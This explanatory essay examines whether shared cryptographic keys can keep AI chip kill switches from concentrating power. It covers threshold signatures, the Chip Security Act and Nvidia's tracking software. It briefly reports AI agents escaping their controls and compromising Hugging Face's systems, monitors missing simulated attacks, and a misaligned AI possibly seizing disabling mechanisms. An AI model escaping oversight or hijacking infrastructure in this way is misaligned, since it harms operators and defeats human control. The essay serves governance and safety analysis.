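# Whether shared cryptographic keys resolve the kill-switch dilemma in AI chips

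## The kill-switch dilemma and the arithmetic of shared keys

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable systems link thousands of them in data centres, so people who want governments to be able to restrain AI are interested in the chips. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through chips: inspectors can detect a large cluster, sellers can exclude a buyer, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps of production.

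A kill switch is any mechanism that lets an outside party stop an AI chip from working, whether by sending a stop command or by withholding permission to run. The idea is still mostly theoretical. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put enforcement embedded in the chip among the least mature.

The dilemma is that a switch strong enough to stop a dangerous AI system or a reckless developer is also strong enough to coerce everyone else who depends on the chips. Several proposals would therefore use cryptographic keys to split control among states or independent bodies, so that none of them could use the switch alone. Whether that removes the concentration of power depends partly on the simple arithmetic of shared keys and partly on things that no key controls, such as who makes the chips.

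### Why people want a switch, and why buyers fear it

AI companies already have emergency stops of a kind. OpenAI rebuilt its own after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed the same half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 attacks every time.

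These defences are software, and the company whose system has gone wrong operates them. A strong AI system also runs across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop it. A lock inside the chip would work below the level of software. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a chip that needs valid authorisation to run. Anyone able to withhold the authorisation could cut off the computing that a rogue system needs. The same lock would work against a developer who ignored a legal order to stop.

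A remote kill switch would also work against a hospital network or a foreign ministry. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman examined American proposals to track exported chips and disable them remotely, and saw "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". He drew on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use the term "weaponised interdependence" for a state's use of its control over a hub in an economic network to coerce others. The holder of a remote switch could obtain concessions without using it, by threatening a loss that the other side could not easily avoid.

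*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an observation by Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 work on computing power, that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using governed chips, meaning those with a working licence or rule-enforcing mechanism. That would also weaken the safety case for the switch, since it has no effect on the chips that buyers choose in order to avoid it.

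Kill switches have two further drawbacks that do not depend on a hostile government. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might seize the disabling mechanism and use it to attack computing infrastructure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) raises the objection that a complete halt disrupts every other workload on the same system, when many threats do not call for one.

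### Signatures, split keys and licences

A digital signature is a number that accompanies a message and proves who approved it. Producing a valid signature requires a secret number, the private key, which the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature using only a matching number, the public key, which doesn't need to be secret.

A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how signing works. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 33. The private key is 7 and the public key is 3. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and keeps the remainder, 29. To check the signature, anyone can raise 29 to the power 3 and take the remainder, which is 2, the original message. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that an outsider cannot work out the private key from the public one.

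The private key can also be split among three people. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) explain a simple way to do this in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. In the toy example, the three people could receive the shares 3, 8 and 16. These add up to 27, which is equivalent to the key, 7, because exponents that differ by 20 have the same effect in this small system. Each person raises 2 to the power of their own share, divides by 33 and announces the remainder. The three remainders are 8, 25 and 31. Multiplying them and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, the same signature as before, without anyone having put the key back together.

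This version needs all three people. Other schemes need only some of them, and use an idea that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial curve of degree k − 1. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the curve. Any k people can reconstruct the curve and find the secret, while k − 1 people know nothing about it. A threshold signature (k of n) applies the same idea to signing, so that at least k of the n key holders must take part to produce a signature. A key holder here is a state, company or body that has one of the keys or one share of a key.

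The mathematics of threshold signing is established, but NIST has not standardised it. In January 2026 the agency invited cryptographers to submit designs for public analysis (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

In the schemes above, the finished signature is identical to one from an undivided key, so a chip that can check ordinary signatures can also check shared ones. However, the chip's owner cannot tell from the signature whether five states approved it or one agency did. In the simplest schemes, a "dealer" creates the whole key before handing out the shares, and a dealer who kept a copy could sign alone. Brandão and colleagues describe ways for the holders to generate a key jointly, so that no dealer ever has it, and ways to issue new shares of the same key with a different k and a different n. The threshold therefore depends on the key holders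 and their arrangements, and inspecting the chip will not reveal it.

States that want their approval on record can instead use a multi-signature scheme, in which each party keeps its own key pair and whoever checks the result can see who signed. Such schemes also allow more complex rules than a minimum number of signatures, such as requiring one from each of three groups.

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip must receive to keep running. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketched, a regulator periodically renews the licence, the chip's producer administers it, and a chip whose licence has expired stops working or slows down. If the signature on the licence is a threshold signature, no key holder can grant permission alone.

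### The same threshold, opposite effects

A shared key can control permission to keep running, so that the chips stop unless enough key holders act. It can instead control a command to stop, so that the chips keep running unless enough holders act. It can also control changes to the rules, such as a new limit on what the chips may compute or a new list of key holders.

"Several parties must agree" sounds like the same protection in each case, and it isn't. Take n key holders, of whom k must sign. If b of them refuse, n − b remain willing. The signature fails when the willing holders number fewer than k, so when n − b is at most k − 1. The smallest b for which this happens is n − k + 1. That number is the size of the blocking group, and rearranging gives

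k + b = n + 1.

Brandão and colleagues make the same point in engineering terms, noting that a k-of-n signing scheme can lose at most n − k participants and still sign.

With five key holders, the number needed to keep the chips running and the number needed to stop them always add up to 6. If 4 must sign a licence for the chips to run, any 2 can stop them by refusing to sign. If only 2 must sign, stopping the chips takes 4 refusals. If the chips instead run until they receive a signed stop command, the numbers are reversed, so when 4 must sign the command, any 2 can keep the chips running by refusing.

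| Signatures required, out of 5 | Holders who can stop chips by refusing a licence | Holders who can stop chips by signing a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

A government that mainly fears runaway AI will want chips to run only with broad consent, while one that mainly fears coercion will want them to stop only with broad consent. No threshold can require broad consent for both. With five key holders, the closest compromise requires three to run the chips and three to stop them, a bare majority either way. Adding key holders doesn't help much, since with nine the balanced point is five and five, still a bare majority.

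Proposals that sound alike can require joint approval for opposite actions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of requiring cryptographic consensus among several independent entities before a chip may be used, which puts the threshold on permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls for multilateral authorisation before anyone throttles chips remotely or revokes a licence, which puts the threshold on stopping. If both thresholds were 4 of 5, two parties could halt the chips in the first system by withholding approval, but it would take four to halt them in the second.

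Putting both mechanisms on one chip does not get around the identity. Suppose a running licence needs 4 of 5 signatures and a stop command also needs 4 of 5. Any two holders can still shut the chips down by not renewing the licence, so the stop command only adds another way to stop them. Designers can, however, set different thresholds for different work, say 2 of 5 for ordinary computing and 4 of 5 for very large training runs. Two holders could then block a very large training run, but it would take four to shut down a country's everyday services. The identity still holds for each licence separately. This arrangement works only if the chip can reliably tell one kind of work from the other, which is much harder to engineer than checking a signature.

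Rule changes deserve at least as much suspicion as stop commands, because the rules may include the signature thresholds. If licences need 4 of 5 signatures but rule changes need only 3, three holders can lower the licence threshold to 3 and then issue licences without the other two. Requiring all 5 signatures for rule changes prevents this, but it also lets any one holder block changes, even to rules that have turned out to be dangerous. FlexHEG, a proposed open design in which a secure processor beside the AI chip enforces agreed rules, depends heavily on which threshold states choose for rule changes.

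A key holder who is offline because of a power cut has the same effect on licence renewal as one who deliberately refuses. Suppose each of five holders is unavailable one day in twenty, independently of the others, and the chips need a new licence every day. If all five holders must approve, renewal fails on about 83 days a year. If any four are enough, it fails on about 8 days a year, and if any two are enough, it fails roughly once in ninety years. Longer licences would keep chips running when holders are unavailable, but they would also delay an emergency stop, since a chip with three weeks left on its licence can run for three more weeks whatever the holders decide.

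Attackers face the same asymmetry. With a 4-of-5 threshold, a thief must steal four shares to forge a licence, but a saboteur can stop the chips by knocking two holders offline. This illustrates why Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold simply means higher security. A holder might also obstruct quietly by contributing a faulty share that spoils the combined signature. Some schemes can detect this and still produce a correct signature, but designers have to choose one that does.

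All of these counts assume that the holders decide independently. If three of the five are close allies of one large power, that power's government may in effect decide for a blocking group of two or even three.

### A start switch with a veto for everyone

Sastry and colleagues proposed one of the earliest detailed versions of shared control over AI chips, a "start switch" for large AI workloads. Engineers would modify the hardware and software so that chips begin processing such a workload only when all the parties have signed it. In a domestic setting, the parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The aim was to subject the riskiest training runs, and the riskiest uses of finished models, to more scrutiny than a single developer would apply. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify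 it.

One precedent cited for shared keys is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorised people to take part before anyone can use the weapon. Such a lock reduces the risk that one person's mistake or malice causes a catastrophe. The comparison works well enough for the start of a dangerous training run, but much less well for a licence for chips already in service. Keeping a warhead locked on an ordinary day does its owner no harm, but a data centre loses work every hour it is locked, and people who had no part in the dispute may depend on that work.

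Requiring "all the parties" sets k equal to n, so the blocking group has one member. Sastry and colleagues wrote that this mechanism can be seen as diffusing power, because no one can act alone in a way that endangers everybody, but that it could also "concentrate enormous power" in each party that holds a veto. They added that well-meant systems with many vetoes have a record of blocking desirable changes, sometimes including the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

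Both descriptions are correct, and the identity shows why one always comes with the other. If everyone must consent, each party has the least possible power to start a run and the greatest possible power to prevent one. A veto holder who cares nothing about AI safety could still demand a trade concession in exchange for its signature. Lowering k weakens that kind of blackmail but also lets a smaller coalition approve something reckless.

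Key holders also need information about a training run to judge it, but the developer may regard those details as trade secrets, or the state may regard them as military secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggested research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Without some such method, a key holder must either sign without knowing what it is approving or demand access to a rival's secrets before signing.

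### Five powers

A threshold describes who can make a signature, and it is tempting to read it as a description of who has power. To find out whether a scheme for sharing keys really disperses control, one has to ask who holds each of five powers:

1. The power to stop chips already in service. With licences this belongs to any blocking group; with a stop command it belongs to any k holders. It also belongs to anyone who secretly has the whole key.
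2. The power to stop them selectively. Selective denial means stopping the chips of one user or country while others keep running. Much depends on whether the holders sign one licence for all chips or a separate one for each country. With a common licence, those who refuse to sign lose their own chips too, which should make them think twice. With separate licences, two holders out of five might cut off a neighbour at no cost to themselves.
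3. The power to change the rules, including the rules about who signs.
4. The power to make the chips. The manufacturer installs the public key against which the chip checks every licence, and a dishonest one could install another.
5. The power to withhold what comes next, whether that is the next generation of chips or access to AI systems better than anything the other side has.

Thresholds bear directly on the first three but cannot break up the industries that the last two belong to. Kellerman notes that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only producer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips, and that Nvidia has between 70 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly concludes that hardware governance in general repositions the concentration in the chip supply chain rather than eliminating it, but that joint and auditable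 institutions might put that concentration to better use.

The F-35, an American fighter jet flown by many allied air forces, shows how much power a supplier can have without a kill switch if it can withhold support. Kellerman reports that the United States has no switch to disable the jets remotely, despite rumours that it does. But the jets need constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that all of this "flows back through the United States", which can block it or turn it off.

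## United States tracking and licensing of Nvidia chips

Nvidia maintains that its AI chips have no remote off-switch, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which would make them similar to the F-35 in this respect. But the US government controls who may buy the chips and is now adding ways to find out where they end up. It does this alone, largely through Nvidia, without any shared key.

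American export rules keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, but smugglers get around them. A researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* said that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill of that name, gives an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Nvidia disputes the scale, and in a statement relayed by Infobae it called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has.

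### Finding a chip by timing its replies

In the most discussed method of tracking, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, which proves which chip answered. The server measures how long the reply took and uses the delay to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The method doesn't need GPS, whose signals don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake.

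Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply reaches a server t milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip must therefore be within 150t kilometres. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so light would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in Hainan or anywhere further north.

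Signals cross a network more slowly than light crosses empty space, and they take detours and wait in queues. A chip that really is in Malaysia might therefore take 20 milliseconds to respond, which proves very little about its location. Using more servers helps, because each response time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Operators can also get a sharper estimate by basing it on the delays they normally see over a given distance instead of the speed of light. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who rents a fast private line can then make the chip respond sooner than normal and appear closer than it is.

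An owner can always delay a chip's response, but a regulator can treat a late response as suspicious. Copying the private key out of the chip would be much worse, because a second device in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The method works only if the owner cannot extract the key.

CAIS Action Fund estimates that tracking could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, while an engineer whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 expected it to show only which country a chip was in. He thought even that would be a large improvement for the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls and had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate. The cost looks small. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

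Tracking does not interfere with what a chip computes. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, the server gets no answer and US officials may learn that the chip is missing, but it keeps working. The owner faces consequences only if people act, for example by opening an investigation or refusing to sell him more chips. Tracking a chip's location also does not identify who is renting it from abroad. The Commerce Department now tries to control such rentals through separate remote-access rules.

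Tracking a chip is different from stopping it, but not very different. O'Gara and colleagues mention geofencing, in which a chip works out its own location and restricts itself when it is somewhere forbidden. A failed location check then stops the chip without an investigator being involved. Geofencing would use the same timing servers as tracking and would differ in what the chip does with the result.

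### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. This was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, but the three measures had already survived the negotiations in which the White House typically lobbies for final changes.

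The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced AI chips have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring the owner's inventory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets Commerce choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits of the buyer's premises, so the mechanism need not rely on timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes this version.

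That choice matters because audits are easier to fool. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Exame describes an American prosecution in which the accused allegedly used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Even a replica that might pass a visual check couldn't sign a challenge with the missing chip's key.

The committee's version would give Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, or until December 2027 if the Act became law this month. Commerce would also have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and the Secretary of Commerce could make them compulsory within up to two more. A buyer who accepts the 2027 rules therefore can't be sure what an American official will require of chips sold in 2030. The Secretary can change the rules within limits that Congress sets, and foreign buyers have no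 vote.

The reporting duty also puts the burden on the buyer. CAIS Action Fund says companies would notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The committee text that Rehman quotes is broader and calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time for checks or repairs. A data centre could therefore be reported, as a smuggler would be, because of a badly configured firewall.

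The chip industry has fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's people had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

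Nvidia's own products support Foster, whose word alone wouldn't settle the matter because he wants the bill to pass. When Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) appeared, the company was still claiming that it couldn't track chips after selling them. By December of that year, it had privately demonstrated software that does so. Tracking hasn't been tested against an owner who is trying to defeat it, and the customers who volunteered for Nvidia's software can't provide that evidence. The bill's sponsors conceded in a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton that no tool is foolproof.

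### Nvidia makes its own tracker compulsory

Customers install the software, called Fleet Intelligence, on their servers, and it sends readings such as temperature, power use and location to an Nvidia-hosted online dashboard. TRT World described the location feature in December 2025 as an optional update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The software is open source and only reads data. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot disable a chip. Jacobs also thought it would do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

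In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that the company was using those benefits as leverage. It also noted that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

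On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

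That is a small number for this industry. O'Gara and colleagues say the cluster that trains a single leading AI system typically has more than 100,000 chips. The number is also lower than CAIS Action Fund's estimate of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. The new requirement should raise it, but TecnoAndroid (*Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026) found no timetable in the announcement and no explanation of how Nvidia would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar (*Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*) found no stated penalty for a company that refuses.

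Nvidia may not need to state a penalty for breaking a tracking rule. Neoclouds are companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, and each will want the next generation as soon as its competitors have it. Nvidia can therefore enforce the rule by deciding whom to supply first, even if it can't switch chips off.

### From tracking to permission

Foster would like to go beyond tracking. When he first described his plans to Reuters in May 2025, he wanted both to verify where chips are and to prevent them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act included only location verification.

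Foster now intends to return to licensing with a bill next year, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review interview. Anyone operating an advanced processor would need a licence, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters noted in 2025 that such licence checks would be technically harder than tracking.

The effect of Foster's proposal depends on details he has yet to settle in a bill. If a chip needs permission only to join a network, a smuggler might still run it in an isolated data centre. If it checks its licence only when it starts up, the smuggler could avoid the check by never restarting it. A licence that expires closes both gaps, but it also gives whoever issues renewals power over the owner for as long as the chip is in use. With expiring licences, Foster's proposal would be a full kill switch, controlled by a single issuer unless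 the bill provided for more.

Two think tanks had developed versions of this in 2024. The Center for a New American Security called its version an "operating licence" and paired it with hardware on the chip that could show a third party how much computation a training run had used, or what data it had used. An operator who refused to report, or who used the chips for unauthorised purposes, could lose the next renewal. The licence would have enforced rules about what people compute as well as where they compute it.

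RAND, a research institute, proposed "offline licensing", in which each licence allows a chip a certain number of calculations. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, gives the example of Nvidia selling 10,000 chips to an Indian company, which then passes them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could withhold further licences, and the chips would become useless once they had used up their allowance. Intel already sells similar licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, as O'Gara and colleagues note, although a customer who doesn't buy one loses only those functions.

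Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, opposed both proposals. He argued that the mechanisms would make American chips more expensive without benefiting customers, and that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. He also argued that the controls would mainly send revenue to foreign competitors, because China already had a stock of chips and was developing its own supply.

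Castro's strongest argument was that American officials would hardly accept a foreign licence server for the computers in American data centres, so he saw no reason to expect even close allies to accept an American one. Those officials had objected to Chinese-made drones and to TikTok, and had warned that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads or gain access to cranes in American ports.

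The claim about lost sales is harder to judge. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the current bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law, and foreign manufacturers responded to it by marketing satellites free of American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

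The satellite case shows that buyers can leave when they have another supplier. Huawei's figures are weaker evidence, because they concern sales inside China, where American law already keeps Nvidia's best chips out. They don't show that a buyer in Germany or Saudi Arabia would choose Huawei to avoid a tracker. Transformer judged that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, and CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking could even increase exports, since Washington would have less reason to restrict whole regions for fear of smuggling. That argument is plausible for tracking but much less so for a licence, which would expose every buyer to a threat that a tracker doesn't pose.

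### The backdoor accusation

China objected before Congress had passed anything. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down.

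Nvidia denied that its products have a backdoor, a hidden way around the normal security controls, that would allow remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025). The company added that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. In the same week, however, the director of the White House science office confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking.

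The Act's supporters answered that tracking is not a kill switch. This is true of timed replies, since a chip that answers a challenge keeps computing wherever it is. CAIS Action Fund goes further and claims that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it cites says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause would not prevent a company from adding a switch or a later Congress from demanding one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, read the 2025 draft as banning features that disable a chip "without due process" and as leaving throttling to a later study. Even on that reading, an American procedure would decide whether a chip could be disabled.

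Supporters of location verification stress that it needs no new hardware, because Nvidia can add it to existing chips with a software update. This is one of their best arguments, but it may also worry foreign buyers, who will naturally ask what else Nvidia could add after delivery. Buyers can read the source code of Fleet Intelligence, but that tells them little about the chip itself. The regulator's accusation, as Schneier quotes it, rested on what American experts had supposedly revealed, and it may well have been false of the H20. Nvidia still has no simple way to prove that a chip has no kill switch, and Foster's plan has given Beijing a better argument than it had in 2025.

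### What shared keys would change for a buyer

Tracking involves no signature that lets a chip run, so there is no signing threshold to set, but states could share the work of measuring where chips are. O'Gara and colleagues cite a location protocol that still gives the right answer when some of the servers are compromised. If several states ran the servers, no single state could falsely report that a data centre in Abu Dhabi had sent its chips to China. The Commerce Department and Nvidia would still decide what to do about a true report.

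A licence could be shared more fully if five key holders, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and China, signed a common licence that needed only three signatures. This would be a large improvement for a European buyer, because if Washington refused to renew during a trade dispute, the EU, Japan and the Emirates could keep the chips running. A Gulf buyer would have similar protection, but it might be less reliable, since Europe and Japan could share American suspicions about smuggling and also refuse to sign.

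The scheme conflicts with Foster's purpose, which is to stop chips that have reached China illegally, because under this rule China and any two partners could license those chips. The United States would presumably insist that no licence is valid without its own signature. It could then stop everybody's chips alone, as it could with a single key. The other four governments would gain only a further way to stop chips, because any three of them could also block a renewal. The European buyer would therefore be worse off than if the United States held the only key.

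The licences could differ by region. Chips in Europe might need any three signatures, while chips in China would need an American one. That would protect European buyers without defeating the export controls, but each chip would have to verify its location before running, and the servers that locate it by timing its replies would become part of the kill switch. States that had agreed on how to share the signing key would also have to agree on who runs those servers.

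Sharing the key would also answer only some of Castro's objections. It could remove the fear that Washington might act alone, if Washington gave up its veto. It would not make the mechanism cheaper or give the customer a reason to want it. A Chinese share in the official key also would not reassure Beijing that there is no hidden second key, because that depends on how the chip was designed and made.

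For buyers in the Gulf and Europe, the most immediate pressure from the United States in December 2026 comes from the allocation of future chips rather than from a key. A neocloud that refuses to install Fleet Intelligence can keep using the chips it has, but it risks losing its place in the queue for new ones, which Nvidia and the Commerce Department control.

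## Operating licences signed by several parties

Two proposals from 2025 would require AI chips to have operating licences that expire, whereas a chip that Nvidia tracks keeps working even if its owner stops responding. Both would allow several states or bodies to share the power to grant the licences. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes how to build these chips. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested how international bodies might use them to slow AI development everywhere at once.

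An earlier, simpler version checks licences in firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that a firmware update could add this check to existing chips within a year if they had a few common security features. But a firmware check is a single point of failure, and a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might get past it. The 2025 design therefore builds the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Ansari considers the 2025 design the most detailed one for a hardware kill switch.

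### An allowance that runs down

Any licensing mechanism has three parts, according to O'Gara and colleagues: a licence, a meter that measures use, and an action that slows or stops the chip. Petrie puts the meter and the action into a small circuit called a security block, and scatters thousands of these blocks across the chip. Each one performs some simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. It works as follows:

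1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, who holds the private key.
2. The authoriser signs the nonce and returns the signature, which serves as the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs. At zero it stops, and the rest of the chip can no longer compute correctly without it.

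The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because yesterday's licence answers yesterday's number. Each nonce is 128 bits long, so the same one is very unlikely to come up again. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own total is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, but the risk is negligible either way.)

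Most of each block's circuitry checks signatures. This takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the total.

An attacker usually has to break a computer system's security only once, but unlocking one of these chips would mean defeating most of its many blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie mainly wanted to stop a secret, well-funded private group from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A state that takes part in designing or making the chips would be much harder to stop.

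No one has built this design yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) places hardware-enabled controls on computing in its lowest readiness category, which covers technologies that have no working prototype or still have important aspects undefined. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

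### Why permission has to expire

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that if chips ran freely until they were sent a stop signal, their owner could block it. They conclude that a licence that expires is the only reliable remote off-switch. A chip in a shielded room with no internet connection would never receive a stop signal, but it wouldn't receive a new licence either, so its allowance would run out.

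The number of signatures a licence needs determines how many states must refuse to sign in order to stop a chip. If any two of five states can grant a licence, four must refuse to block it. States that want stopping to require four of them, even when the owner resists, therefore have to use licences that any two can grant. A stop command that needs four of five signatures would work only on owners who let it through.

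Expiry also makes chips depend on a working connection to the authoriser. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. But a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it loses power. If a storm cut a hospital's power and communications, its chips would stay idle after the power returned until someone restored the link or brought new licences on a storage device.

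A secret facility, such as a military data centre, may have no outside connection, but its operators would have to send nonces out to get licences back. Petrie estimates that the nonces would total about 10 kilobytes and accepts that operators may worry that other data could leave with them.

### What a quorum of signers protects

Petrie's design works with a single authoriser. He leaves open who that should be, and mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. He introduces a quorum, a minimum number of parties who must act together, mainly to guard against someone stealing the key and issuing unlimited licences.

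A quorum protects well against stolen keys but poorly against signatories who refuse to sign. Petrie wants to prevent anyone from exploiting the security blocks to obstruct legitimate use. But if a licence needs signatures from four of five governments and two decline, the chips would stop as their designers intended, without anyone exploiting a flaw.

Losing keys could be worse than having them stolen. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every key, the chips would be permanently disabled, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With a 4-of-5 threshold and no backups, permanently losing two keys would have the same effect. But each backup must also be guarded, and a government may not want to keep copies of its key in another country.

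Officials probably wouldn't consider each licence, because there would be too many. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Unless engineers found a way to cover many requests with one signature, every participating government would have to run servers that sign automatically, and its officials would decide only which requests the servers should not sign.

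The authoriser can easily deny licences to a particular company or country by not answering its requests. A random nonce doesn't reveal which chip produced it, but the request still comes through the chip's owner. Anonymous requests might help. Petrie and colleagues suggest them for a similar problem, in which the servers that verify a chip's location could disable it by ignoring its messages, but they note that the authority could refuse to answer anyone who stays anonymous.

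*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents partly through licensed chips, treats control of the signing key as governing authority itself. On that view, the choice of signers is the most important decision in the design, and it is also the decision engineers have done the least to settle. Ansari considered the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, but found that nobody had produced a detailed design for a scheme that requires several jurisdictions to agree.

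### Key holders fixed at manufacture

The manufacturer builds the public keys into the blocks' circuits, where nobody can rewrite them. Petrie preferred this to adding the keys after manufacture because it leaves less room for mistakes or deliberate misconfiguration. The precaution is sensible because anyone who could replace the public key with their own could license the chip for as long as they liked. But it also means the designers choose the key holders before the chip leaves the factory.

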